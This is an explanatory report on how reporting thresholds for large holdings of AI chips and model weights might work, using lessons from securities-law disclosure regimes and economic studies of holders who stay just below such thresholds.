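# Reporting Thresholds for Large AI Compute Holdings and the Problem of Under-Reporting

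## What a reporting threshold is and what counts as an AI compute holding

A reporting threshold is the amount of something above which its holder must file a report. Governments set such thresholds for shareholdings, short positions (bets that a share price will fall), foreign bank accounts, hazardous chemicals and nuclear material. Under-reporting is the amount by which declared holdings fall short of actual holdings. It can be lawful, since holdings below the threshold need not be reported. Some governments have begun to set similar thresholds for the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, and for the models themselves. Judging whether these could produce a reliable record of who holds large stocks of either requires knowing how reporting thresholds work and how they have failed elsewhere.

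### The five parts of a reporting regime

Suppose an investor is buying shares in a listed US company that has 100 million voting shares. She does not have to report a holding of 4.9 million. Once she holds more than 5 million, she has crossed the reporting threshold of 5% of the class and must file a form called Schedule 13D with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator.

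A reporting threshold needs a rule for deciding whose holding is being measured. The SEC's guide for investors, *Schedules 13D and 13G*, defines the beneficial owner as anyone who directly or indirectly shares the power to vote the shares or the power to sell them. If an investor puts her shares in a cousin's name but keeps either power, they still count as hers. People who act together count as a group and must aggregate their holdings before comparing the total with the threshold. According to the SEC's fact sheet on recent amendments, *Modernization of Beneficial Ownership Reporting*, a group can exist without an express agreement if its members act in concert to buy, hold or sell.

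A reporting rule also sets what the report must contain, who receives it and when it is due. The investor has five business days (formerly ten days) to file a first Schedule 13D and two business days to report a material change. Investors who don't intend to control the company can file the shorter Schedule 13G, and some institutions have until 45 days after the end of the calendar quarter to do so. A fund that passes 5% in early January may therefore legally go unreported until mid-May.

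The check compares the report with another source, such as the company's share register or an intermediary report, which a broker, bank or other go-between files about its customer's holding. The penalty for filing late, wrongly or not at all can be a fine, loss of the right to vote the shares or, in some regimes, prison. These parts depend on each other. A 5% threshold achieves little if an investor can split a 9% holding between two companies she controls and have them counted separately. Even a heavy fine does little to deter under-reporting if nobody checks the reports.

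### Reports, licences, caps and bans

A reporting duty doesn't limit how much someone may hold. Our investor can file at 5.1% and keep buying. A licence requirement would make her get permission first, a cap would limit how much she could hold, and a ban would stop her from holding any. These rules are easy to confuse because they can all depend on a number, and US export controls on AI chips have used several of them at once.

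The newest example is an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control agency of the US Commerce Department. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million units of computing power (the unit is explained below). These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or other listed countries. This is a licensing threshold, but the rule also contains a reporting duty with no such threshold. Suppliers to five countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, are exempt from a new licence requirement when the end user is a US-headquartered company, provided that monthly reports name the parties, their ultimate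 parents, the product and the quantity.

The closest example to a cap is the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the US government never enforced and has now rescinded. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains that, under the rule, officials would have presumed in favour of licences for many countries, up to a ceiling for each. A licence rule can also act as a ban. The law firm Wiley Rein's *Commerce Expands EAR End-User Controls With New "50 Percent Rule"* (2025) notes that being on the US list of restricted entities amounts to an export ban when officials review applications with a "presumption of denial".

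Someone who expects a refusal has far more reason to hide chips than someone who only has to report them, because the first could lose the chips while the second gives up some privacy and staff time. If a government uses its reports to decide whom to cut off, it should expect people to report less honestly.

Who can read the reports also matters. A Schedule 13D goes to the SEC, the company and the exchange, and anyone can look it up in EDGAR, the SEC's online database, so rivals, journalists and the company itself can spot errors. But the investor's plans also become public while she may still be buying. A regulator can ask for more sensitive detail, such as the location of valuable hardware, in a report that only it will see, but then only the regulator can spot an error.

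### Four sources of under-reporting

Suppose the investor wants a large stake without appearing in EDGAR. She can stay below the threshold by holding 4.9 million shares. When many holders do this, an unusual number of holdings end up just under the threshold, which is called bunching. She can also hold part of the stake in a form the rule does not cover. For example, she could buy 3 million shares and sign a contract with a bank that pays her the gain on 3 million more without giving her the shares. She can also file late, file a wrong figure, or not file at all.

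A holder can lawfully stay below the reporting threshold or hold compute in a form the rule does not cover. Late, inaccurate and missing reports are breaches, though not always deliberate ones. For example, a group of companies may have forgotten to include a subsidiary when adding up its compute. Lawful avoidance and breaches need different remedies, because larger fines do not affect holders who are outside the rule, and a lower threshold does not stop others from ignoring it.

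Even the regulator is not always clear about what is lawful. In the mid-2020s, companies with headquarters in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced US AI chips, but it appeared that they could rent time on the same chips in other countries' data centres, as the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts. BIS had earlier advised that providers of computing capacity fall outside the export rules because they ship nothing to their users. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes that advice and calls the new rule restricting remote access a significant policy shift. BIS now says its October 2023 rule had prohibited such rentals all along. That was a licensing rule, but a reporting rule based on chip ownership would likewise miss companies that rent chips.

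### Chips, clusters, training runs and weights

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a structure called an architecture. Developers train the model by exposing it to data and repeatedly adjusting the parameters to improve its predictions. Training is mostly multiplication and addition, and AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), do enormous numbers of these operations in parallel.

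A cluster is a group of chips wired together so that they can share one job, such as a training run. Clusters of more than 10,000 chips were rare in 2019, but within a few years the developer xAI had built one with 200,000, called Colossus. A training run produces the model's weights, the learned values of its parameters, which fit in a set of computer files.

Running a trained model, called inference, also requires chips. A single request takes little computing. But *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, points out that all the requests to a widely used model can together take several orders of magnitude more computing than its training. The same hardware can often do both, so a count of someone's chips indicates their computing capacity but not whether they are using it for training or inference.

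### Measuring compute

People use "compute" to mean both hardware and the work that hardware has done. A stock of chips is measured by counting the chips. The rate at which they can calculate is measured in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, where a floating-point operation is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. The total work done, for instance in a training run, is measured in FLOP. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares this total to the distance a car has travelled. In that analogy, FLOP/s is the car's speed, and the stock is the number of cars in the garage.

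The total number of operations a chip performs is its rate multiplied by the time it runs. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, an older chip that can do 312 trillion operations per second and would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. At their theoretical peak, 10,000 H100s would need about 117 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, the training threshold in a 2023 US executive order that President Trump later revoked, and 20,000 would need about 58. Real runs take longer because chips do not sustain their peak. Converting a threshold on total operations into a threshold on chips therefore requires an assumption about how long the chips run. A threshold on chips has the advantage of applying from the day they are installed, before any run has begun.

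US export controls use a measure called total processing performance (TPP). The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives the formula for a chip:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds a third to the result. By industry convention this counts as two operations, so the formula multiplies MacTOPS by 2, which normally gives the figure on the maker's datasheet. The bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers multiplied. If a chip has several processing units, their values are added, and if it works at several bit lengths, the highest resulting TPP counts.

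For the H100, NVIDIA lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, with an asterisk. The asterisk matters, because the figure assumes "sparsity", a method in which the chip skips zeros that fall in a set pattern. The TPP rule counts only dense operations, without skipping, and the dense rate is half as high:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

The H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits, but its TPP is the same. A holder who used the advertised speed would unintentionally declare about 31,700 TPP per chip, double the true value. The 2023 rule's main threshold for a controlled chip is 4,800 TPP, or 300 trillion dense operations per second at 16 bits. The 12 million TPP in the November 2026 rule equals roughly 760 H100s; The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats a press estimate of about 750.

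Researchers more often count in H100-equivalents. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, defines a chip's value in this unit as its peak rate of dense 8-bit operations divided by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's rate, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. This measure usually ranks chips in the same order as TPP, because most chips double their speed when the bit length halves. If a chip had the H100's 16-bit speed but ran no faster at 8 bits, it would match an H100 in TPP but count as only half an H100-equivalent.

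Both measures rely on chips' specifications on paper, but real performance also depends on memory and on how fast chips can pass data to one another. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out tasks in many steps) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute had grown 2.6-fold. A threshold set in TPP would have missed much of the growth in inference capacity. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advises lawmakers to provide for replacing the metric as well as updating the number.

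### Compute holdings and model holdings

A compute holding here means the stock of AI chips that a person or company owns, operates or has the use of. The owner, operator and user may all be different. For example, a finance company can own 1,000 chips that a data-centre firm runs and an AI developer rents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* separates the compute developers use from the compute they own for this reason. A rule that requires only owners to report will not reveal the developer, but if all three must report, their declarations will total 3,000 chips and somebody will have to match them up.

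Aggregation raises a similar problem between sites. Each of two data centres with 500 H100s has about 7.9 million TPP, below the 12 million line in the November 2026 rule, but together they are well above it. The rule adds them up if they are "linked", meaning that they share computing resources or workloads, so whether they cross the line depends largely on evidence of how the operator runs them.

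A model holding is possession of a model's weights, whether or not the developer has released the model. Setting a threshold for model holdings is less straightforward than setting one for chips. Chips take up floor space, draw power and cannot be duplicated at will, whereas weights can be copied like any other file, and a second copy does not make the model more capable. Lawmakers have therefore based their thresholds on the total FLOP used to train the model.

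There is no agreed standard for what counts toward that total. The EU's AI Act includes compute used for fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) and for generating synthetic data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the large initial run, partly because fine-tuning usually used about 1% as much compute. They accept that improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Their 1% figure dates from 2024, before developers put large amounts of compute into reinforcement learning after pre-training, and the case for excluding later stages looks weaker now. Until a regulator sets a counting method, two developers could honestly report different totals for identical models.

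### Why governments might want to know

More training compute tends to produce more capable models, and some capabilities, such as finding ways to break into computer systems, are dangerous if misused. A government with a list of large compute holders would know who could train or run the most capable models, possibly before they do it. Heim and Koessler add that training compute can be estimated in advance, that outsiders such as cloud providers can verify it, and that its cost keeps small firms out of scope. Export-control agencies also want to find out where restricted chips ended up. Much of the public information currently comes from estimates. Epoch AI, working from customs records, estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. The main objection to a compute threshold is that compute is a crude proxy for danger. Some models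 trained with little compute may be harmful, many large clusters are used for ordinary tasks such as recommending videos, and better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given capability. Heim and Koessler concede most of this and conclude that a compute threshold should serve as a first filter to help regulators decide where to look more closely. Regulators can use it this way only if the large holders are actually on the list.

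## How securities law makes large holders report

US law has required large shareholders to report since 1968, and regulators have since built similar regimes for investment managers, short sellers, futures traders and holders of government bonds. The thresholds range from 0.1% of a company to 10% of a bond issue. Only some of the reports are public, and one regime requires them only when the government asks. Most of these differences follow from each regime's purpose.

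### Stakes that could lead to control

Schedules 13D and 13G give the market notice of significant acquisitions and possible changes in control, as Mondaq's *Final Rules Issued Amending SEC Schedules 13D and 13G Beneficial Ownership Reporting* explains. Before 1968, someone planning a takeover could buy a large stake from shareholders who did not know a bid was coming. Congress first set the reporting threshold at 10% of a share class and lowered it to 5% two years later.

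The filings are public because other shareholders need the information while they are deciding whether to sell. They also need to know what the buyer wants. *SEC Adopts Final Rules to Amend Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rules* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the disclosures as covering both identity and intentions. On a Schedule 13D, the buyer says where her money came from and whether she plans to merge the company, sell its assets or replace its board.

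In October 2023 the SEC shortened the deadlines for filing Schedule 13D, unchanged since 1968, and Schedule 13G, unchanged since 1977, according to JD Supra's *SEC Amends Deadlines and Other Rules for Reporting Beneficial Ownership*. Under the old Schedule 13D rule, a buyer could cross 5% and keep buying for ten days at a price that did not yet reflect her plans. Activist investors, who buy stakes to press for changes, argued that those ten days were part of their reward for finding badly run companies. The SEC reduced the ten days to five business days.

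The deadlines for the shorter Schedule 13G vary with how much the SEC worries about the holder:

- Banks, insurers, pension funds and registered advisers that buy in the ordinary course of business have until 45 days after the end of the quarter. If they pass 10%, they must file within five business days of the end of that month.
- Other passive investors, who must hold less than 20%, have five business days from the purchase that takes them over 5%.
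- Some holders never made a purchase that triggers Schedule 13D, for example because they owned their shares before the company registered them with the SEC. They also have 45 days from the end of the quarter.

The new Schedule 13G deadlines took effect in September 2024. Since December 2024, filers have also had to submit their data in a structured format (Alston & Bird, 2023), so that anyone can compare thousands of filings by computer.

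### Three funds that file as one

Suppose a company has 100 million voting shares, and three funds under separate managers own some of them. Fund A holds 3.1 million shares, Fund B 2.4 million and Fund C 1.2 million. None is near 5%, and if each bought only because it liked the company, none has to report, although together they hold 6.7%.

On Monday 2 March 2026, the three managers agree to vote together to replace the board. Nobody buys a share that day, but because of the agreement the law now treats the three funds as a group that owns 6.7 million shares, which is over the threshold. The group's Schedule 13D is due by Monday 9 March. The funds can file jointly or separately, but each must identify the others.

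On 16 March, a week after that deadline, Fund C buys another 1.1 million shares and now holds 2.3%. The 2023 amendments attribute a member's purchases to the group once it has formed, as Jenner & Block's *SEC Amends Schedules 13D and 13G Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rules* notes, so the group's holding rises to 7.8%. A change of 1% of the class counts as material, so the group must amend its filing by 18 March.

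If one manager had controlled the votes of all three funds, the group rule would have been unnecessary. The manager would have been the beneficial owner of all 6.7 million shares and would have had to report them from the start.

Whether investors have formed a group is hardest to judge when they have signed nothing. In 2022 the SEC proposed a rule to define when investors form a group. IR Impact's *SEC proposes cutting time for activists to reveal positions* (2022) gives the example of an investor who tells another about a coming Schedule 13D, after which the second investor buys. Shearman & Sterling's *SEC Accelerates Schedule 13D/G Filing Deadlines and Issues Guidance* (2023) reports that the SEC eventually issued guidance instead of a new rule. Under the guidance, shareholders who only exchange views about a company do not form a group, but an investor who tips off others so that they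 will buy may form one with those who buy.

In the example, the company's share register looks the same on 1 March and 2 March. An investigator would have to find the agreement in emails, phone records or the pattern of trading.

### Large portfolios

Form 13F comes from a 1975 law and has little to do with takeovers. Pension funds, banks and other institutions owned a growing share of the US stock market by then, and Congress wanted to know what they held and how they might be affecting prices. The law required reports from managers with investment discretion (the power to decide what to buy and sell) over at least $100 million of listed US shares and certain related securities.

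The threshold applies to the manager's whole portfolio. A manager with $99 million of such shares does not have to file a list of its holdings, even if they are all in one company (although it may then need to file a Schedule 13D or 13G). A manager with $101 million must list nearly every position, except very small ones. The list gives each security's name, the number of shares, their value and who can vote them. It does not include short positions.

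Managers file within 45 days of the end of each quarter, and the SEC publishes the reports on EDGAR. A holding on 31 December may therefore not become public until mid-February. Shares bought in January and sold in early March never appear. The reports are adequate for studying institutions' influence on the market but far too slow for a company facing a takeover. Errors in the reports, covered in a later section, limit their value further.

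In July 2020 the SEC proposed raising the threshold to $3.5 billion. It calculated that the total value of US shares had grown from $1.1 trillion in 1975 to $35.6 trillion, so the new threshold would represent about the same fraction of the market as $100 million had originally. Nearly 90% of filers could have stopped reporting, while the remaining reports would still have covered about 90% of the dollar value.

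Most commenters opposed the plan, including many listed companies. These companies used Form 13F to identify their shareholders, and a small company's shareholders are often small managers. Keeping 90% of the dollar value would not help a company whose investors had all dropped off the list. Opponents also pointed out that the 1975 law expressly allows the SEC to lower the threshold but does not mention raising it. The SEC never adopted the increase.

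The $100 million threshold is still in force. PRIA's *SEC Modernizes Form 13F for Billion-Dollar Stock Portfolio Disclosures* (2025) summarises a September 2025 notice in which the SEC sought to keep using the form. The list of planned rules in Ropes & Gray's *SEC Announces 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026) does not include a change to the form.

### Short positions in the EU and the UK

A short seller usually borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back more cheaply. Regulators want to know about large short positions because heavy short selling can speed up a fall in prices or be part of an attempt to manipulate them. But publicity exposes a short seller to a risk that an ordinary shareholder does not face, because rivals who learn of the position can buy the shares to push the price up, which may force the short seller to buy them back at a loss.

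Since 2012, the EU has used two thresholds for reporting short positions. A holder's net short position is what it has sold short minus what it owns, with derivatives counted on both sides. When this reaches 0.1% of a company's share capital (0.2% until 2022), the holder must privately notify the national regulator by the next trading day, and again at each further 0.1%. At 0.5%, the holder's name and position become public. Private notification gives regulators an early warning without exposing the holder. Because disclosure at 0.5% is public, some holders have a reason to stop just below it, which the next section examines.

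The UK inherited this system but no longer publishes individual positions. Since 13 July 2026, under *PS26/5* from its regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the public sees only the total of the reported positions in each company, without names. Holders must still report privately to the FCA at 0.2% and again at each further 0.1%, according to Mondaq's *Capital Markets FCA Publishes New Rules on Short Selling*. The FCA also moved the reporting deadline to 23:59 on the next working day.

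Suppose four funds are short of the same company, by 0.6%, 0.4%, 0.3% and 0.15% of its shares:

- Under the old UK rules, the public would have seen one named fund with 0.6%.
- Under the new ones, it sees a total of 1.3% and no names.
- The 0.15% position stays out of the UK total because it is below the threshold. In the EU, the regulator would know about it but the public would not.

Under the UK change, the public learns more about how heavily investors are betting against a company but less about who they are. Outsiders can no longer check a named fund's declaration. But a short seller who only wanted to avoid publicity no longer has a reason to stay below 0.5%. The FCA says the reform reduces the burden on firms while preserving its oversight, which is plausible because the regulator still receives the individual reports.

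### The US short-position report that nobody has filed

The United States has no comparable system in operation. During the 2008 financial crisis, the SEC temporarily made large managers file weekly nonpublic reports on short positions above 0.25% of a company's shares or $10 million. Congress ordered permanent disclosure in 2010, and the SEC adopted Form SHO for this purpose in October 2023.

The SEC's *Short Position and Short Activity Reporting by Institutional Investment Managers* requires a manager to report a short position in a company that files reports with the agency if the position averages at least $10 million or at least 2.5% of the company's shares over the month. The report is due 14 days after the month ends and gives the month-end position and each day's net change. Morrison Foerster's *U.S. SEC Further Delays Compliance Dates* (2026) notes that the filings are confidential.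 The SEC would publish only totals for each security, about a month after the period ends.

Either threshold alone would miss some positions. The two are equal for a company worth $400 million, where a $10 million short position is 2.5% of the shares. In a company worth $100 million, a manager reaches the percentage threshold first, with a position of $2.5 million, which is small in dollars but could matter a good deal to that company. In a company worth $1 trillion, a manager reaches the $10 million threshold first, at 0.001% of the shares. The SEC wanted to make it harder for managers to avoid disclosure by trading just below a single threshold.

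The SEC also made the rule more lenient before adopting it. The original proposal would have required a report if a position reached $10 million on any one day, but the final rule uses the monthly average. A manager with a $30 million position on 5 of the month's 21 trading days and none on the others has an average of about $7.1 million. If that is also less than 2.5% of the company, the manager does not have to report it. Averaging spares managers who exceed the threshold only briefly, but it also hides large positions that they close quickly.

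Commenters disagreed about where to set the threshold. Some law firms wanted 5%, to match Schedule 13D, and one commenter suggested $100 million instead of $10 million. A group representing small investors wanted the lowest possible threshold so that it would be harder for firms to game. The case for matching Schedule 13D seems weak to me, because a 5% stake matters for its voting power, which a short position doesn't carry.

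No manager has yet had to file the form. Industry groups sued, and in August 2025 a federal appeals court sent the rule back to the SEC, along with a related rule on securities lending, because the agency had not assessed the combined economic impact of the two. The court did not strike down the rule, but the SEC has exempted managers from it until January 2028, so the first filings are due on 14 February 2028, according to Morgan Lewis' *Short Sale Reporting on Form SHO Compliance Date Further Extended to 2028* (2025).

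Even that date may not hold. FindKnowDo's *SEC Delays Compliance for Short Sale and Securities Lending Rules* records an objection from Caroline Crenshaw, then an SEC commissioner, that the agency could have done the missing analysis quickly and was instead signalling that firms need not prepare. She has largely been proved right. Corso's *SEC Tees Up Revised Short Sale, Securities Loan Rules* (2026) reported on 20 November that the SEC had told the White House it plans to update both rules.

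### Reports from brokers and reports on demand

In all the regimes described so far, the holder files the report, but the US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), gets most of its information from reports filed by intermediaries. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date, and a trader who controls enough contracts may be able to corner a market. The CFTC watches for this and enforces limits on how many contracts a speculator can hold, so it needs to know about positions within a day.

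Each day, brokers and clearing members (the firms that settle trades with the clearing house) report to the CFTC every customer account that holds at least a set number of contracts in any one delivery month. For corn the number is 250, or 1.25 million bushels. The firm reports all of that customer's positions in the commodity, including the small ones, and identifies who owns and controls the account. The CFTC keeps the individual reports confidential and publishes weekly totals by type of trader.

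A trader cannot keep a position out of this system just by failing to file, because the broker has its own records and a legal duty to report. But each broker sees only the accounts it carries. If a trader holds 200 corn contracts with each of two brokers, neither account reaches the reporting threshold of 250. The CFTC therefore also collects information on who controls which accounts, and can demand details from the trader directly.

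The US Treasury uses a different reporting system for its own bonds. In August 1991 the investment bank Salomon Brothers admitted that its traders had submitted bids in customers' names without permission, which let the firm get around a 35% limit on what one bidder could buy at a Treasury auction. A firm that controls most of an issue can force up the price for traders who have promised to deliver it. Congress responded in 1993 by allowing the Treasury to demand reports from large holders.

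These large-position reports are due only when the Treasury calls for them. A call names a security, a past date and a threshold, which must be at least 10% of the issue. Anyone who controlled that much on that date has a few days to report to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and the reports stay confidential. The Treasury had a reason to limit reporting, since it borrows by selling these bonds and buyers who dislike constant reporting might demand a higher interest rate.

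Calling for reports after the fact also keeps holders from trimming their positions for the reporting date, as they could before a fixed quarter-end, because they don't know in advance which date will matter. But the Treasury has to suspect a problem or run a test call before it learns anything.

### Percentages and fixed sums

The regimes measure size in different ways:

| Regime | Reporting threshold | When the report is due | Who can read it |
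|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 13D | Over 5% of a share class | 5 business days | Everyone |
| Schedule 13G | Over 5% of a share class | 5 business days, or 45 days after quarter-end | Everyone |
| Form 13F | $100 million portfolio | 45 days after quarter-end | Everyone |
| EU short positions | 0.1% of share capital | Next trading day | Regulator; everyone from 0.5% |
| UK short positions | 0.2% of share capital | Next working day | Regulator; public sees totals |
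| Form SHO (from 2028 at the earliest) | $10 million or 2.5% of shares | 14 days after month-end | SEC; public sees totals |
| Futures positions | Number of contracts, such as 250 for corn | Daily | CFTC; public sees totals |
| Treasury large positions | Set in each call, at least 10% of the issue | A few days after the call | Treasury and New York Fed |

The dollar value of a percentage threshold changes with the company's value, so nobody has to amend the rule as the company grows. If a company's value rises from $1 billion to $10 billion, the 5% line rises from $50 million to $500 million. The threshold also limits the number of reports, since no more than 19 unrelated holders can each own over 5% of the same class of shares.

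But a holder can apply a percentage threshold only if she knows the total. Form SHO has a separate threshold of $500,000 for companies that do not report to the SEC, because managers may not be able to find out how many shares such a company has. The SEC chose a sum close to the median value of a 2.5% position in the over-the-counter shares for which it had data. A percentage threshold for AI chips would have the same problem, because holders would need a reliable, current figure for the total stock of chips.

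A fixed sum is easier to apply, but whom it covers gradually changes as an industry grows. For example, the SEC must separately consider the costs of its rules for "small" investment funds, which it defines by a fixed limit on assets. Mondaq's *SEC Proposes To Modernize "Small Entity" Definitions For Funds And Advisers* reports that about 62% of funds counted as small in 1982 and only 0.6% did by 2024, as the industry's assets grew from about $297 billion to $41.6 trillion. The SEC now proposes to raise the limit from $50 million to $10 billion and adjust it for inflation every ten years. Inflation adjustment alone would not have prevented the problem, because fund assets grew 140-fold while consumer prices roughly tripled.

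Raising a fixed threshold can exempt many filers with little loss of coverage when a few holders own most of the total. In April 2026 the SEC and the CFTC proposed raising the threshold for Form PF from $150 million to $1 billion. Form PF is a confidential report on hedge funds and other private funds that regulators use to look for risks to the financial system. The agencies estimate that the share of SEC-registered advisers who must file would fall from 70% to 40%, while the share of private fund assets covered would fall only from 96% to 94% (Mayer Brown, 2026).

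A second proposed change would reduce coverage more. It would raise the threshold for detailed filing by advisers with large hedge funds from $1.5 billion to $10 billion. About 65% of these advisers would no longer have to file the extra detail, leaving roughly 81% of hedge fund assets covered, according to the National Law Review's *Regulators Hit Reverse*. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much of the danger comes from the very largest funds. A similar attempt to reduce the number of filers while keeping most assets covered failed for Form 13F because companies wanted to identify particular shareholders, which high asset coverage did not guarantee.

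Fixed thresholds for compute would go out of date much faster. The value of US shares grew about 32-fold in the 45 years after Congress set the $100 million threshold. At the 2.6-fold annual growth that Epoch AI reported for 8-bit compute, the same increase takes less than four years.

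## Positions kept just below the threshold

A hedge fund that is short 0.49% of an EU company's shares stays off the public register, which lists short positions of 0.5% or more. Without the register, the fund might have shorted 0.8%, in which case it has given up part of its bet to stay anonymous.

Holders can lawfully avoid public disclosure by keeping their positions below the threshold. Each can conceal only a position smaller than the threshold, but any number of holders can do this. For example, ten funds that are each short 0.49% of a company would together be short 4.9% without any of their names becoming public.

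A fund that stopped at 0.49% to avoid publicity looks the same as one that never wanted a larger position. Because researchers can't tell which individual funds were avoiding publicity, they look for bunching just below the threshold across all holders.

### How economists measure bunching

To know how many holders to expect just below a threshold, economists count the holders in each size band, set aside the bands near the threshold, and fit a smooth curve through the rest. The curve gives an expected number for the bands they set aside. For the band just below the threshold, they then calculate:

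excess = (observed − expected) ÷ expected

Here is an example with invented numbers, in which holders must report at 100 units:

| Size of holding | Observed holders | Expected holders |
|---|---|---|
| 60–69 | 180 | 180 |
| 70–79 | 160 | 160 |
| 80–89 | 140 | 140 |
| 90–99 | 150 | 120 |
| 100–109 | 70 | 100 |
| 110–119 | 80 | 80 |
| 120–129 | 60 | 60 |

Away from the threshold, the count falls by 20 from each band to the next, so the 90–99 band should contain 120 holders. It contains 150, an excess of 25%. The band just above the threshold has 30 fewer holders than expected, which suggests that about 30 holders trimmed their holdings to avoid reporting. We can't tell from these counts which 30 of the 150 they are.

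The method assumes that the counts would follow a smooth curve without the threshold, and that the threshold doesn't affect holders far from it. Something else at the same number, such as a tax rule, could also cause a pile-up. A good check is to repeat the calculation for years when the threshold did not exist.

### US companies that stay under $75 million

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required US listed companies to hire an outside auditor to vouch for their internal financial controls. The SEC at first postponed this duty for companies with a public float (the market value of shares owned by outsiders) below $75 million, and Congress permanently exempted them in 2010. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Debt-Equity Choice When Securities Regulations are Scaled by Equity Values* (2016) points out that much of the cost of complying is fixed, so it weighs most on small companies.

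Dharmapala (2023), in *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*, sorted the float figures from companies' 1993 to 2015 annual reports into bands $1 million wide. He then fitted a curve to the number of observations in each band, leaving out the bands from $66 million to $83 million. For the years after the Act, the curve predicted 1,121 observations between $66 million and $75 million, but the actual number was 151 higher, an excess of about 13%. He found no bunching before the Act and almost none after 2009.

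Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, found that firms bunched just below three public float thresholds, at $25 million, $75 million and $700 million. The bunching appeared only in years when each threshold was in force, so it is unlikely to be a coincidence.

The two studies draw different conclusions from bunching about the burden of the rules. Ewens and colleagues infer that disclosure and governance rules cost the median listed company 4.1% of its market value. Dharmapala thinks the modest amount of bunching casts doubt on claims of a heavy burden. But he notes that companies may not bunch because the rules are cheap to follow or because staying small is expensive. For the same reason, compute holders might mind reporting even if they don't bunch below a reporting threshold.

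Researchers also differ on how companies stay below the threshold. Ewens and colleagues find that they mainly replace equity with debt and leave their operations unchanged. According to Dharmapala's summary, Gao, Wu and Zimmerman's earlier *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (2009) found that some had cut investment and paid out more to shareholders. Dharmapala also cites a 2016 study in which companies facing high compliance costs counted more of their shareholders as insiders, which lowers the reported float without changing the company itself.

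### Short sellers who stop at 0.5%

The best evidence on investors' holdings comes from Germany, where the financial regulator, BaFin, receives confidential reports of short positions too small for the public register. Using both the public and the confidential records, Jank, Roling and Smajlbegovic (2021) concluded in *Flying under the radar* that positions accumulate just below the public threshold because certain investors never publicly disclose any of their positions.

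The working-paper version, Jank, Roling and Smajlbegovic's *Flying Under the Radar* (2016), covers November 2012 to March 2015, when the confidential threshold was still 0.2%. Its data contain about 279,000 observations, each recording one investor's position in one company on one day. Hedge funds account for 66% of them. In 79% of the observations, the position was below 0.5% and therefore confidential.

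A simple count shows no obvious pile-up of positions just below the 0.5% threshold. But the band from 0.4% to 0.5% includes investors who had already been above the threshold and were reducing their positions. They had less reason to stay below it, because their names were already public. The economists therefore separated positions that were at their highest level so far from those that had once been higher. Of the positions at their highest level, 17.0% were in the band, compared with 8.6% of the others.

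The two groups also behaved differently as they approached 0.5%:

| | 0.3–0.4% | 0.4–0.5% | 0.5–0.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **At record high:** chance that the next change is an increase | 42.3% | 33.8% | 51.4% |
| **At record high:** average stay in the band, in trading days | 21.3 | 26.0 | 16.7 |
| **Once higher:** chance that the next change is an increase | 36.0% | 37.9% | 30.2% |
| **Once higher:** average stay in the band, in trading days | 12.6 | 11.7 | 11.8 |

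Short sellers nearing the threshold for the first time were less likely to add to a position than those in the bands on either side, and they left their positions unchanged for longer. Those who had been above the threshold before did not hold back in this way. The difference remained when economists compared short sellers of the same company on the same day, and when they compared one investor's positions in different companies on the same day. Neither news about a company nor a fund's shortage of cash can therefore explain it.

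The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, repeated the analysis with 210,341 positions from 19 countries, reported by about 1,000 holders. Its *Report on Trends, Risks and Vulnerabilities* (2018) again found no clustering in the raw count, even in narrower bands. But positions at a record high stayed just below the threshold for 35 days on average, compared with 30 and 25 days in the neighbouring bands. In both datasets, the total count alone did not reveal the avoidance.

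In the German data, 16.1% of all short sellers reached the 0.4–0.5% band in at least one company but never went higher in any. Another 14.6% stopped in the band below, and 5.4% in the band above. Those two bands average 10%, so perhaps 6% of short sellers held back because of the threshold. This estimate is rough and probably too high, because avoidance also reduces the number in the band above.

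### Why they avoid publicity

The same investors tended to avoid disclosure repeatedly. On an average day, an investor had about a 2% chance of moving up a band. Just below the threshold, that chance fell by an extra 0.91 percentage points for investors who had never publicly disclosed a short position, and by an extra 1.61 points for those with no public filings of any sort. Jank and colleagues also tested whether investors were only hesitating before they crossed, and found no support for that. Jank, Roling and Smajlbegovic's summary for the German central bank, *Short selling below the radar* (2017), describes the decision to avoid disclosure as mostly a matter of principle.

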